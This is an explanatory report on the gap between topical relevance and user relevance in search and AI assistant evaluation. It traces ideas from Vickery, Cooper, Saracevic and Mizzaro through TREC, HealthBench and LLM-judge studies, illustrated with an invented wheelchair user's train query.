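# Topical Relevance and User Relevance in AI Assistants: When a Correct Answer Does Not Meet the Need

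## Two meanings of a relevant answer

In information science, relevance is the relation between a piece of information and the purpose someone wants it for. The field has used the word in two senses since the 1950s. Topical relevance means that the document and the question share a subject, such as late trains. User relevance is how well a document or answer meets the need of the person who asked, as that person judges it. Researchers who evaluate search engines have mostly measured topical relevance, since anyone who has read the question can judge it. People who test AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude face the same choice. They rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the replies, and a reply can earn full marks without helping the person who typed the question.

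### A correct answer for Ruth

In an invented example, Ruth, who uses a wheelchair, is going to a Sunday concert in Eastmere and has to get home to Holm afterwards. She asks an assistant, "What time is the last train from Eastmere to Holm on Sunday?" The assistant replies that it leaves at 23:10, which matches the timetable. But the only step-free way to the platform is a lift that station staff lock at 21:00 on Sundays, so the last train Ruth can board leaves at 20:52.

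Ruth's information need is everything she has to find out to get home, including the lift's operating hours. Her written question covers only part of that need, and she may not know that anything is missing. If the question were in a benchmark with 23:10 as the reference answer, the benchmark label (the recorded verdict on the reply) would be "correct". Any assessor would readily agree. An assessor is anyone other than the asker who judges a reply against the written question, a reference answer or a list of criteria.

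Ruth's judgement of the answer depends on what she knows. If she has used the station before, she sees at once that 23:10 is no good to her. If she hasn't, she thanks the assistant, makes her plans, and is satisfied until she discovers the problem at about eleven o'clock on Sunday night. Task success is a separate matter. It depends on whether she got home by train, which a friend could check without asking Ruth what she thought of the answer.

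An answer can also meet the user's need and still be marked wrong. An assistant that had stored a mention of the wheelchair from an earlier conversation might have answered 20:52. That reply would be wrong according to an answer key that lists only 23:10, even though it is the one that gets her home.

### Vickery's distinction

The two senses of relevance come from two papers that B. C. Vickery gave to the International Conference on Scientific Information in 1958. One of them, *The Structure of Information Retrieval Systems*, treats relevance as a relation between subjects. A searcher names a subject, and the system returns the items filed under it, along with items on broader, narrower or neighbouring subjects if the designer so chooses. The designer can set these limits without consulting the searcher.

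In the companion paper, *Subject Analysis for Information Retrieval*, Vickery asked how finely an index should divide its subjects and offered two criteria. The first, "literary warrant," requires that an index be able to express any subject on which authors have written. The second, "user relevance," takes the searcher into account, and Vickery called it the controlling one. Authors have written about the destruction of bacteria by dyestuffs and about the destruction of dyestuffs by bacteria, so literary warrant justifies separate entries. But a searcher who asks for one may also find papers on the other relevant. Vickery argued that only a study of the system in use could settle how much division was worthwhile. The paper also sketches a machine that would count the items users rejected, so that its operator could narrow later searches.

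Unlike Vickery's searcher, who accepts more than the index does, Ruth accepts less than the answer key does. The original idea was also narrower than its later use, since it concerned how wide a range of subjects to retrieve. Mizzaro (1997), in *Relevance*, a history of the concept, restates it as a contrast between "relevance to a subject" and a user relevance that refers to what the user needs. That broader version lasted, though later theorists have disagreed over who is entitled to judge user relevance. Mizzaro also distinguishes the problem a person faces, the person's mental picture of it, the request in ordinary language, and the query typed into a system. In this scheme, the locked lift is part of Ruth's problem before she is aware of it, so asking her to write a fuller question may not help.

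### How a test collection works

A test collection is a fixed set of documents, topics and relevance labels that researchers use to score search systems without users. *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010) traces the method chiefly to Cyril Cleverdon, whose Cranfield II collection dates from the early 1960s. Cleverdon asked the authors behind about 200 recent research papers to write down the question their paper had addressed and grade its references from 1 to 5 for relevance to that question. Students then checked all 1,400 documents in the collection against every question and sent likely additions back to the authors to judge. The best-known early collection therefore came close to letting askers judge relevance for themselves, although the authors wrote their questions after finishing the research.

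The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started in 1992, moved further from the person asking the question. Its main task in the 1990s modeled an information analyst searching on someone else's behalf. According to Sanderson, TREC's own assessors produced 50 topics a year by testing candidates on the documents and discarding those with too many or too few relevant results. One topic, on the effect of foreign textile imports on the US textile industry, has a short title, a one-sentence description and a longer narrative that specifies what counts as relevant, down to details such as dyeing and knitting.

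Research groups ran the topics through their systems and returned up to 1,000 ranked documents for each. TREC pooled the top documents from every list, often the first 100. An assessor, where possible the one who had written the topic, read the pool in order of document number so that no system's ranking could influence the judgments. Under the working test in TREC's *Data* (2000), a document is relevant if you would use information from it when writing a report on the topic. One usable passage is enough, and the label is either yes or no. TREC treats documents that no assessor has read as irrelevant.

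The report in that test is imaginary. So is the person in a later exercise on medical searches, for which TREC (2022) told assessors to assume a user looking to answer a medical question. The assessors work carefully and consistently, but they have no personal stake in the result.

Once the documents are labeled, evaluation relies mainly on three scores. Suppose Ruth's question becomes a topic, with a narrative under which any document giving the time of the last Sunday train is relevant and pages about station facilities are not. The assessor labels four documents in the collection relevant. A search system returns five documents, including three of those four.

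| Rank | Document | Assessor's label | Precision down to this rank | Ruth's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sunday timetable | Relevant | 1/1 | Not relevant |
| 2 | History of the railway line | Not relevant | 1/2 | Not relevant |
| 3 | Poster of first and last trains | Relevant | 2/3 | Not relevant |
| 4 | Notice of lift hours, with the last train reachable by lift | Not relevant | 2/4 | Relevant |
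| 5 | Concert hall's travel page | Relevant | 3/5 | Not relevant |

Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, here 3/5, or 0.6. Recall is the share of the collection's relevant documents that the system retrieved, here 3/4, or 0.75. Neither figure depends on the order of the list, although a searcher would much rather have the good documents at the top. Average precision takes account of order. It adds up the precision at the rank of each relevant document and divides by R, the number of relevant documents in the whole collection:

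AP = [sum over ranks r of P(r) × rel(r)] / R

P(r) is the precision over the first r documents, and rel(r) is 1 if the document at rank r is relevant and 0 otherwise. For the assessor's labels this gives (1 + 2/3 + 3/5) / 4, or about 0.57. The missed document adds nothing to the sum but still counts in R, so it lowers the score. The mean of this score over all topics, called mean average precision, became one of the standard ways to rank search systems.

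With Ruth's labels, only one of the same five documents is relevant, the notice at rank 4 that shows which train she can board. Precision therefore falls to 0.2, recall rises to 1 and average precision is 0.25. A second system that returned only the notice would score 0 with the assessor's labels and 1 with Ruth's, so the two sets of labels rank the systems in opposite orders.

That reversal matters because the usual defence of test collections is that they rank systems reliably. In *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees lists the simplifications they make: topical similarity stands in for relevance, the user's need doesn't change, and one set of judgements represents everyone. Voorhees argues that the absolute scores mean little and that the purpose is to compare systems. Three independent sets of judgements for 48 TREC topics produced highly correlated system rankings, even though individual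 labels differed. Techniques that performed best in the laboratory also went on to improve working search systems.

The comparison of assessors is a good defence against the complaint that assessors disagree. It is a weaker defence against Ruth's complaint, because all the assessors worked from the same written topics, and a second assessor for Ruth's topic would leave out the lift too. Experiments with real searchers test more directly whether labels are a good guide to what people achieve, and some found that they are a poor one.

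### How assistant benchmarks produce labels

Benchmarks for assistants get their labels in four main ways, and many combine them.

| Kind of label | Who judges | What the judge sees | Is the need the judge's own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | The question's author, in advance | The question, before any reply exists | No; usually nobody has the need |
| Expert rubric | Specialists write criteria; a person or a language model applies them | The conversation and the reply | No; the specialist imagines the asker |
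| Preference vote | A website visitor or a paid rater | The question and two replies side by side | Possibly for the visitor, no for the rater |
| LLM judge | A large language model following a prompt | Whatever the prompt includes | No |

Early medical benchmarks scored AI models against answer keys. *MoveBench* (2026), a benchmark for sports and health coaching, describes how MedQA, PubMedQA and MedMCQA tested models on medical exam questions or on their comprehension of biomedical papers. Examiners try to include everything a candidate needs in the question, so a correct answer is unlikely to miss an unstated need. These tests produce an AI-alone score, which is the model's accuracy when it receives the complete task and answers with no person involved. This score is a fair measure of medical knowledge. Ruth's question looks like an exam question, but nobody checked that it was complete.

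Rubrics can cover more of the asker's situation than an exam key, because the experts who write them can foresee things the key leaves out. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the HealthBench rubrics, which have 48,562 distinct criteria. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes one group of conversations that tests whether the assistant notices missing clinical details and asks for them. Similarly, a specialist in accessible transport might add a criterion about lifts, so that the answer "23:10" would lose a mark, but only if the specialist thought of it. A language-model pipeline generated most of the HealthBench conversations from scenarios the physicians supplied, so those conversations have no patient who could point out what a rubric had missed.

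Preference votes are the only common label that can come from the person who asked the question. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Some visitors want the answer and others are just trying out the models, but the votes do not show which. Researchers often reuse such prompts with new judges, in which case the labels no longer come from the original asker.

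*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) examines how much those judges are missing. The study sampled 3,580 queries from five benchmark datasets, 2,500 of them from Chatbot Arena. A language model classified about 76% as open-ended and 18% as lacking information essential to any answer. One example is the question of whether coffee is good for you. A reply about antioxidants and alertness suits many readers but may be unacceptable to one with high blood pressure. The study then gave judges invented background on the asker, in the form of follow-up questions and answers. Agreement between judges rose by 3 to 10 percentage points in some settings, and for some pairs of models the winner changed. Because the background was synthetic, the experiment cannot show what the real askers would have preferred, but it does show that the verdicts depended partly on facts the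 judges did not have.

LLM judges make this sort of test easy to run because a researcher can change only the information about the asker. Search evaluation uses them too, and TREC's *2024 RAG Search Track* used automatic labels alongside human ones. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) collected advice on health and money from three leading models of that year and had a fourth model rate its safety from 1 to 7. Without a profile of the asker, the judge rated the advice about 5, or "safe". When given the profile of a highly vulnerable asker, it rated the same advice about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For askers with few vulnerabilities, the score stayed the same or rose slightly.

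Mentioning the wheelchair might not have been enough to get Ruth a suitable answer. Kempermann and colleagues tested a similar remedy by adding up to five personal details to each prompt, chosen either because users said they would be likely to disclose them or because professionals thought them important for safety. Neither choice fully closed the gap between the two ratings. The study measured safety, using profiles invented by professionals and a model judge that the researchers did not validate against human experts, so the exact size of the drop deserves little weight. But ratings dropped for all three models and in both subject areas, as Ruth's case would lead one to expect.

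### Where an assistant differs from a search engine

Evaluating assistants is much like evaluating document search. In both cases, someone writes a fixed question, a judge who usually did not ask it assesses the results, and researchers average the judgments to rank systems. A benchmark designer can therefore use Voorhees's defence that the score need not represent any particular asker, as long as the better assistant scores higher.

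An assistant, however, composes a single answer instead of returning a list of documents. With a list, Ruth can skip the timetable and open the notice at rank 4, but she never sees what an assistant leaves out of its answer. Precision and recall over a ranking have no direct counterpart for a single answer, so benchmarks tend to report accuracy or the share of rubric points earned. Composing an answer can also help the asker. An assistant can combine a timetable with the lift's opening hours to work out 20:52, even if no single page gives that time.

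An assistant can also ask a clarifying question. Ruth could answer "Do you need step-free access?" in a few seconds, and her reply would change the assistant's answer. An ordinary answer key would give a reply that only asks this question a score of zero, because it contains no departure time. HealthBench gives credit for such questions in the conversations designed to test for them. When no benchmark gives that credit, developers who train for a higher score have a reason to prefer an assistant that guesses.

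A label on the first reply also misses what happens in the rest of the conversation. Ruth might read "23:10", ask how to reach the platform, and learn about the lift from the second reply. She might also misread a good answer and never ask. The Cranfield assumption that the need stays fixed was already doubtful for search, and in a chat every reply can change what the user wants to know next. HealthBench includes conversations of several turns, but their text exists before the model under test replies, so the user's messages cannot respond to what that model writes. To credit the assistant for its second answer to Ruth, a designer has to let a person, or a program in her place, write the second question in response to the first answer.

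## The argument over who decides what is relevant

Ruth and an assessor can disagree about the reply "23:10" without either making a mistake, because they are judging it against different things. Information scientists have argued since the 1960s over what an evaluation should judge a text against and who is competent to judge it. Anyone who builds a benchmark for assistants takes a side, usually without saying so, by choosing who writes the answer key.

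### Relevance as logical consequence

One way to settle the matter would be to leave opinions out. William Cooper, an information scientist at Berkeley, tried this in 1971 in *A Definition of Relevance for Information Retrieval*. Take a question with a yes-or-no answer and a store of sentences. Some groups of sentences entail an answer, meaning that the answer must be true if they all are. A group is minimal if the answer stops following as soon as you remove any one sentence. A sentence is logically relevant to the question if it belongs to at least one minimal group. Mizzaro, in *How many relevances in information retrieval?*, puts the definition in symbols: sentence s is relevant to answer r if some set M contains s and

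M ⊨ r, but M − {s} ⊭ r

The symbol ⊨ means "entails". The second condition is needed because a group that entails an answer still entails it after someone adds a sentence about the history of the railway. Without that condition, every sentence in the store would be relevant to everything. A document is relevant if at least one of its sentences is.

Cooper's definition can be applied to two questions about Ruth's journey. The first is "Does a train leave Eastmere for Holm at 23:10 on Sunday?" One timetable entry entails "yes", so the lift's hours are logically irrelevant. The second is "Can Ruth reach the platform at 23:00 on Sunday?" The answer "no" follows from three sentences together: she needs a step-free route, the lift is the only one, and staff lock it at 21:00. If any of the three is removed, the answer no longer follows, so the lift's hours are logically relevant to this question.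 Under Cooper's definition, relevance is objective once somebody has fixed the question, but Ruth and the assessor disagree about which question to fix.

Strict entailment also leaves out things Ruth would want to know. A forum post saying that the lift often breaks down entails nothing about this Sunday. In 1973, Patrick Wilson proposed a looser version called "situational relevance". According to Mizzaro, it took into account the user's goals and the information the user already had, and it allowed for evidence that only makes an answer more probable.

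### What an answer is worth to the asker

Cooper used the word utility for how useful information finally is to a person, which he did not expect logic to measure. In *On selecting a measure of retrieval effectiveness*, Cooper (1973) argued that the user's own estimate of utility would be a near-ideal measure of a system, if anyone could quantify it properly. The sequel, *On selecting a measure of retrieval effectiveness part II* (Cooper, 1973), suggested measuring it by what the user would have been willing to give up, for instance in dollars, to use the system.

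Suppose 100 people ask Ruth's question and all receive "23:10". The reply is worth £1 to each of the 99 who can use the stairs, but Ruth ends up paying £40 for a taxi. The total value is £59, or 59p a person. An answer key would score the same replies at 100%, and yes-or-no verdicts from the askers after the journey would score them at 99%. Only the monetary measure shows that the one failure cost as much as 40 successes brought in. However, a rich asker will offer more than a poor one for the same help. The timing of the valuation also matters, since Ruth herself would have valued the reply at £1 if asked on Saturday.

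Cooper conceded that the direct procedure was impractical and outlined compromises, each based on simplifying assumptions. In Cooper's view, a measure is better the more plausible its assumptions are, and researchers should test those assumptions with validation experiments. This allows the use of assessors' labels, as long as the assumptions behind them are tested.

Soergel (1976), in *Is user satisfaction a hobgoblin?*, replied that Cooper had settled for satisfaction when the proper measure of utility was improvement in the user's task performance. Ruth's case supports Soergel, since her estimate on Saturday is high even though her journey is already going to fail. Library users, too, have often been happy with poor search results. The choice of measure also affects how much recall matters. Cooper held that recall on its own was not a meaningful measure. Soergel thought it unimportant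 or even harmful for many searches and vital for others. Ruth needs one train she can board, and a longer list would get in her way. Someone who asks which of their medicines react badly with grapefruit needs all of them, and has no way of noticing if the reply leaves one out.

Soergel's measure takes more work because a researcher has to find out what happened after the search. In *Usefulness of Information for Achieving Goals with Disjunctive Premises*, da Costa Pereira and Cholvy repeat a 2019 observation by Pertti Vakkari and colleagues that studies typically looked at perceived usefulness rather than at what people did with the information.

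### Five kinds of relevance

Cooper and Soergel both assumed that there was one right thing to measure. Saracevic (1996) disagreed in *Relevance reconsidered*. Relevance is always a relation between a text and something else, and Saracevic distinguished five things a text can be relevant to. The last column of the table applies each of them to Ruth's reply.

| Kind of relevance | What the text has to fit | Criteria | "23:10", for Ruth |
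|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | The query, as the system's own procedure matches it | How well the procedure finds relevant texts, compared with other procedures | Passes if the system found the timetable |
| Topical | The subject of the query | Aboutness | Passes |
| Cognitive | What the user knows and wants to know | Informativeness, novelty, quality | Passes, since she did not know the time |
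| Situational | The task or problem at hand | Usefulness for a decision, reduced uncertainty | Fails |
| Affective | The user's goals and motives | Satisfaction, success, accomplishment | Satisfied on Saturday, stranded on Sunday |

The bottom row is a problem because Saracevic lists satisfaction and success as criteria for the same kind of relevance, yet Ruth's reply meets one and fails the other. Soergel had already given good reason to separate the two.

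Saracevic holds that the five kinds of relevance depend on one another and that none of them is the only one that counts. People usually judge the topic from whatever the system has retrieved, and their motives probably influence all their other judgements. When researchers evaluate systems, they compare judgements from different levels, such as an algorithm's selection with an assessor's opinion of the topic. On this view, the label "correct" on Ruth's reply is a fair description of its topical relevance. People go wrong when they read a benchmark score as a measure of all five kinds.

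Saracevic criticised the user-centred view just as strongly. In 1990 Linda Schamber, Michael Eisenberg and Michael Nilan had defined relevance as depending on users' judgement of how well information fits their need at a certain point in time. This comes close to making the asker the only authority. Saracevic welcomed the attention to people's circumstances but complained that the approach neglected the retrieval system: "Systems framework is user blind, and situational framework is systems blind." The same problem arises with assistants. If Ruth rejects "23:10", a developer cannot tell from her verdict alone whether the search missed the notice about the lift or the model received the notice and did not use it. To find out, the developer also needs labels on the documents.

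### Which version of the need, and at what time

*How many relevances in information retrieval?* places Mizzaro's distinction between a person's problem, their understanding of it, their request and the query within a larger scheme. The paper gives an example of how much these can differ. A professor assigns a ten-page essay on practical uses of artificial intelligence in information filtering. The student has only a hazy idea of what filtering is, takes it to mean retrieval, and asks an intermediary for documents about artificial intelligence in information retrieval. The intermediary types "artificial intelligence AND information retrieval". The student actually needs an explanation of information filtering, followed by documents on the assigned topic, so a document that matches the query very well may be useless for the essay.

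Mizzaro's scheme has four coordinates, one of which is the version of the need. The second is what the user gets: a stand-in such as a title or abstract, the document itself, or the information the user takes from reading it. The third is the component of the need being considered, which may be the topic, the task, the context or some combination. Context covers everything else that affects the search, including money, time and the documents the user already knows. The fourth coordinate is time. Even at a single moment, there are 3 × 4 × 7 = 84 kinds of relevance, because there are three things the user can get, four versions of the need and seven ways to choose one or more of the three components.

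Mizzaro orders the kinds of relevance by how close they are to the one the user cares about. Vickery's relevance to a subject, which relates a document to a query by topic alone, is at the bottom. The kind at the top relates the information the user has received to their real need when the search is over, taking topic, task and context together. The Cranfield and TREC collections are near the bottom, as is an answer key that lists only 23:10.

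The time coordinate makes assistants harder to evaluate, because an answer can change the need it was supposed to meet. Suppose the assistant replies "23:10, but check when the lift closes." Ruth now wants to know when the lift closes, which she didn't a minute earlier. The remark about the lift is a digression if she rates the reply against what she had in mind when she typed her question, but it is the best part if she rates the reply against what she has in mind now.

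The scheme also usefully separates the kind of relevance from the person who judges it. In Mizzaro's classification in *Relevance*, a judgement also varies with whether the judge is the user, how much of the document and the need the judge can see, and when the judging takes place. A judge can also assess at one time what will be relevant at another. So a member of the station staff who hears about the wheelchair on Saturday can judge "23:10" against Ruth's real need, and will do it better than Ruth. F. W. Lancaster's terminology, which Mizzaro reports, does not cover this case. Lancaster called the relation between a document and a request "pertinence" if the user judged it and "relevance" if an outsider did, as though an outsider could judge only from the request.

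But the kind of relevance at the top of Mizzaro's order is also the hardest to measure. Mizzaro, borrowing a comparison from quantum physics, says that the more researchers try to measure real user relevance, the less they can. For example, if a researcher asks Ruth before the trip whether she has thought about step-free access, the researcher has told her what she was missing and changed the need under study.

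### The case for the assessor

The measurement problem is the best theoretical argument for assessors' labels. A test collection deliberately leaves out the user so that the questions and labels stay fixed. A developer can then change one part of a system, run it again and attribute the change in score to that part. Real users can't be held fixed in this way. Ruth cannot judge a second assistant's reply as if she had not learned about the lift from the first, and by Monday she no longer has the need. Saracevic thought the approach one-sided, but still credited it with giving researchers an unambiguous goal and leading to search systems that the public adopted.

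By Cooper's standard, the question is whether the simplifying assumption is plausible. Voorhees's defence assumes only that the better system gets the higher score, and a little arithmetic shows when that is true. Let N be the share of a system's answers that meet the asker's need:

N = c(1 − m) + (1 − c)w

Here c is the share of answers labelled correct, and the unmet-need rate, m, is the share of those answers that leave the need unmet. The last term covers answers that meet the need but are labelled wrong, as "20:52" would be, and w is their share of all answers labelled wrong.

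Suppose assistant A gets 80% of a benchmark right and assistant B gets 90%, with m = 0.25 and w = 0.05 for both. Then A meets the need 61% of the time and B 68%. Both benchmark scores overstate how often the assistants meet the need, but they rank them correctly. In general, if two systems have the same m and w, the one with the higher c also has the higher N, as long as correct answers meet needs more often than wrong ones do.

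Suppose B earned its extra marks by always guessing the person's circumstances instead of asking about them, and its unmet-need rate is therefore 0.40. B then meets the need only 54.5% of the time and falls behind A. The benchmark does not measure this difference, because c is 90% either way.

So the defence holds when rival systems fail to meet users' needs at roughly the same rate. That may well be true of two search engines that return similar lists. It is a riskier assumption for assistants, which differ in how readily they ask questions or add warnings and in how much they remember from earlier conversations.

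### When the asker is mistaken about the subject

So far, this report has treated the asker as the authority whose judgment assessors approximate. Birger Hjørland, a Danish information scientist, criticized the opposition between system and user views of relevance in *The Foundation of the Concept of Relevance* (2010). An algorithm reflects its designers' assumptions about relevance rather than a view of its own, as Saracevic had also pointed out, and a user's view may be wrong. Hjørland and Frank Sejer Christensen had published a definition in 2002 under which something is relevant to a task if it makes achieving the task's goal more likely. Judging this requires knowledge of the subject, because the answer depends on how the world works. Hjørland called this the subject knowledge view and noted that Saracevic had described it in 1975 as the most fundamental view, after which the field largely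 neglected it.

Ruth lacks a fact, but holding a false theory is worse. Another invented asker, Martin, has a stomach ulcer, believes that stress caused it, and asks which relaxation exercises will heal it. One assistant gives him a breathing routine. Another tells him that relaxation is unlikely to cure an ulcer and that he should ask a doctor for a *Helicobacter pylori* test. This bacterium causes many ulcers, and antibiotics can clear it. Martin rates the breathing routine as helpful and the advice about the test as irrelevant, but if his goal is to heal the ulcer, the advice about the test is the more relevant answer.

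A researcher can deal with Ruth's kind of error by waiting, since she will withdraw her approval on her own on Sunday night. Waiting may not help with Martin, because he uses his theory to interpret the outcome as well as the answer. Ulcer pain comes and goes, and if it eases for a few weeks, he will credit the breathing exercises.

An assessor's expertise does not guarantee a correct judgment. A doctor who graded the two replies in 1975 would probably have sided with Martin, because most of the profession blamed stress and stomach acid until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued for the bacterium in the 1980s. When experts disagree, whoever picks the assessor also picks the theory behind the answer key. The assessors who read only Ruth's typed question have no subject knowledge that would help with her problem, because she needs somebody who knows Eastmere station.

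Hjørland's objection implies that the asker is an authority on some matters and not others. Martin knows better than anyone what he wants, what he has already tried and whether he understood the reply. If he is allergic to penicillin, a specialist who doesn't know that could misjudge a reply that recommends a particular antibiotic. But Martin is a poor judge of what heals ulcers. His verdict is still a good measure of user relevance, which is by definition the asker's own judgement. It fails as a measure of usefulness when it rests on a false belief about the subject, so a researcher who cares about usefulness has to check the advice or the outcome separately.

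The objection also doesn't give experts a general right to overrule askers. The definition starts from a goal, and in most conversations with an assistant, it is up to the asker to set that goal. If Martin is already seeing a doctor and wants the exercises because worry about the ulcer keeps him awake, the breathing routine was the better reply. Martin knows whether that is his situation, which a specialist can't tell from the typed question.

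### Usefulness to a language model

In retrieval-augmented generation, which many assistants use, a search component finds documents and passes them to a large language model, which writes the reply. The user may never open the documents. In *Beyond Relevance*, a tutorial for search researchers, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) start from Cooper's distinction between relevance and utility and argue that retrieval should now aim at "LLM-centric utility". They define this as how much retrieved information improves the quality of what the model generates, such as the correctness of its answer. A document that is directly on topic but makes no difference to the answer has no utility by this definition.

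Researchers estimate this utility in several ways. One is to run the model with and without the document d and compare the scores:

utility(d) = score of the answer with d − score of the answer without d

Others measure how closely the answer a model writes from a document matches a reference answer, or how probable the reference answer becomes when the model is given the document.

All of these measures need a reference answer. Suppose the reference answer to Ruth's question is 23:10 and the model, given no documents, replies that it doesn't know, which scores 0. With the timetable, it answers "23:10" and scores 1, so the timetable has a utility of 1. With the notice about the lift, which gives the last train reachable by lift, it answers "20:52" and scores 0, so the notice has a utility of 0. If the reference answer were 20:52, the two utilities would swap, although the documents and the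 model would be the same. The assessor now labels an answer instead of a document, but whoever writes the reference answer still decides what Ruth was asking.

Zhang and colleagues also describe methods that need no reference answer from people. An advanced model writes a "pseudo answer" and uses it to label the documents. This saves a great deal of labour, but the difficulty remains, since a model that sees only Ruth's typed question will most likely write 23:10.

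The proposal improves on document labels in some respects. It needs one answer key entry for each question instead of the label for each document that a traditional test collection needs. LLM-centric utility can credit any document that helps, including one that no assessor has read. It can also credit documents that are useful in combination, such as the timetable and the lift's hours, which a model combines to reach 20:52. This is Cooper's minimal group with documents in place of sentences. Utility can also be specific to one model, because a model that has already memorised the timetable gains nothing from reading it.

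That last idea is close to Saracevic's cognitive relevance, except that the model takes the user's place. Some of the methods in the tutorial treat the model as having information needs, which researchers infer from signs of uncertainty, such as words to which the model gave a low probability. The system then searches for information to fill the gap. A model that is confident about 23:10 shows no such uncertainty. The gap is in Ruth's knowledge of the station, and measuring the model's confidence in the timetable won't reveal it.

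Zhang and colleagues recommend LLM-centric utility partly because it is easier to measure, and so to optimise, than usefulness to people. It is easier to measure because whoever wrote the answer key has already decided what counts as a good answer. Optimising for it then builds the key's omissions into the product. In some systems, the model writes its own search queries and is trained by reinforcement learning, with answer quality as the reward. If the answer in the key is 23:10, that training rewards searching for timetables but not looking up the lift.

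The definition doesn't require such a key. "Generation quality" could mean anything a researcher can score, including whether Ruth got home. Utility would then mean what Soergel wanted it to mean in 1976, and measuring it would require finding out how her journey went.

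## Search engine studies: do assessors' labels predict what searchers get?

Finding out whether search results helped someone takes time and money, so for decades search researchers mostly relied on assessors' labels instead. Around 2000, a few researchers began to test whether the labels predicted how well people did. They gave searchers a task and a system that had scored either high or low on the labels, then counted what the searchers found. The studies' results conflicted, partly because they counted different things. Before these studies, researchers had a more basic worry, that assessors disagree with one another.

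### When assessors disagree

In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Voorhees (2000) measured how much assessors disagreed and how their disagreement affected system rankings. The assessors' labels had an overlap of 0.36, where 1 would mean complete agreement, but the system rankings based on the different sets of labels had a correlation of 0.890.

The correlation here is Kendall's tau, which goes through two rankings of the same n systems pair by pair:

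τ = 2(C − D) / (n(n − 1))

C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. With a tau of 0.890, about one pair of systems in 18 changes order when the labels change. Rankings can stay similar despite so much disagreement between assessors because a strict assessor lowers every system's score, and odd decisions about single documents tend to even out over dozens of topics.

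Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated the exercise on a newer TREC collection. Its 43 topics are search queries with no description or narrative. Eight search researchers relabelled short passages from it, two people to a topic, using four grades of relevance. The overlap fell to 0.15, partly because four grades leave more room for disagreement than a yes or no. Tau was 0.897, almost the same as in 2000.

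The annotators also wrote down how they interpreted each query. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one annotator imagined a sibling of someone with cerebral palsy who wanted to know what to expect. The other imagined a medical reader who already knew both conditions and needed only the link between them, and so labelled almost everything irrelevant. Both interpretations are reasonable, but if a real person typed the query, neither annotator could find out what that person wanted.

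Stable rankings are therefore weak evidence that labels match searchers' needs. Voorhees's tau compares the rankings produced by two sets of assessors' labels, and every assessor for Ruth's topic would leave out the lift. To learn whether labels match needs, a researcher has to compare a ranking from assessors with a ranking from searchers.

Even between assessors, a high average correlation can hide exceptions. When Parry and colleagues applied their new labels, systems that use large language models, or were trained to imitate them, changed rank more than most. Systems that had GPT-4o reorder the results of a simple keyword search fell significantly. The researchers suspect that years of tuning on the same popular collection have fitted some systems to the original assessors' opinions.

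They also scored their own annotators as search systems, by ranking the passages by the annotators' grades and comparing that ranking with the original labels. The annotators scored about 0.81 on nDCG@10, which measures how well the top ten results are ranked and has a maximum of 1. Leading systems already score between 0.78 and 0.80. A system that scored well above 0.81 would be predicting the original assessor's labels better than another careful person can, and it's hard to see how that would help anyone else.

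### Twenty-four searchers and six topics

Hersh, Turpin and colleagues (2000), in *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, made the comparison with searchers. They first used a "batch" evaluation, which uses an ordinary test collection and no searchers, to choose two systems that should differ greatly. They ran various ranking formulas on 14 topics from earlier years of TREC, over Financial Times articles from 1991 to 1994. The baseline, TF-IDF, ranks an article higher the more often it contains the query's words, and gives rare words more weight. Its average precision was 0.213, while the best formula, a variant of Okapi, scored 0.385, or 81% higher.

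Twelve librarians and twelve graduate students then searched on six new topics, three with each formula, through identical screens and with up to 20 minutes a topic. Every topic asked for a list. One of them was "What countries import Cuban sugar?", and the searcher had to save at least one article for each country. The measure of success was instance recall:

instance recall = instances covered by the saved articles / instances on the assessor's list

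The assessor's list for Cuban sugar had 12 countries, so a searcher whose saved articles covered six of them scored 0.5.

Searchers averaged 0.39 with Okapi and 0.33 with TF-IDF. The p-value was 0.226, so if the formulas were equally good for searchers, about 23% of such experiments would show a gap at least this large. Hersh and colleagues concluded that batch and user experiments do not give the same results, and later writers have often cited the paper as evidence against test collections.

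The paper's own figures show a problem with this reading. The researchers also ran the batch evaluation on the six topics that the searchers had used, and there Okapi's lead was only 17.6% (an average precision of 0.324 against 0.275). Hersh and colleagues point out that these topics had about three times as many relevant articles each as the earlier 14, which may have helped the weaker formula. Selection probably played a part too, since the formula that comes top on 14 topics is likely to have had some luck on them. The labels therefore predicted a gain of 17.6% for this experiment, and the searchers' gain in instance recall was 18.2%.

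On those figures, the difference in searchers' instance recall matched the labels' prediction of about 0.06, but the experiment was too small to confirm that the prediction was right. A rough calculation from the p-value, treating the estimate as normally distributed, suggests that the true difference could plausibly be anything from about −0.04 to 0.16. That range includes both the predicted difference and zero, and allowing for the fact that there were only six topics would widen it.

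The first half does not hold up so well once the topics are taken separately.

| Topic | Relevant articles | Average precision, TF-IDF | Average precision, Okapi | Change | Searchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408i | 71 | 0.587 | 0.627 | +6.8% | No clear difference |
| 414i (importers of Cuban sugar) | 16 | 0.205 | 0.285 | +38.7% | Better with Okapi |
| 428i (falling birth rates) | 40 | 0.055 | 0.229 | +318.5% | No clear difference |
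| 431i | 161 | 0.469 | 0.569 | +21.3% | No clear difference |
| 438i | 206 | 0.286 | 0.212 | −25.8% | No clear difference |
| 446i | 58 | 0.050 | 0.022 | −56.6% | No clear difference |

The two averages are close by accident, because the gains came from different topics. The searchers' whole gain came from the topic on Cuban sugar. About 60% of the batch gain came from the topic on birth rates, where the searchers did no better with Okapi. Without birth rates, the batch gain shrinks to about 7%.

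So the experiment doesn't show whether labels predict what searchers achieve. Hersh and colleagues cautioned that they had tested one kind of task with six queries. Their only explanation for why Cuban sugar stood out was that it had far fewer relevant articles than the other topics, which could magnify chance differences in how people searched.

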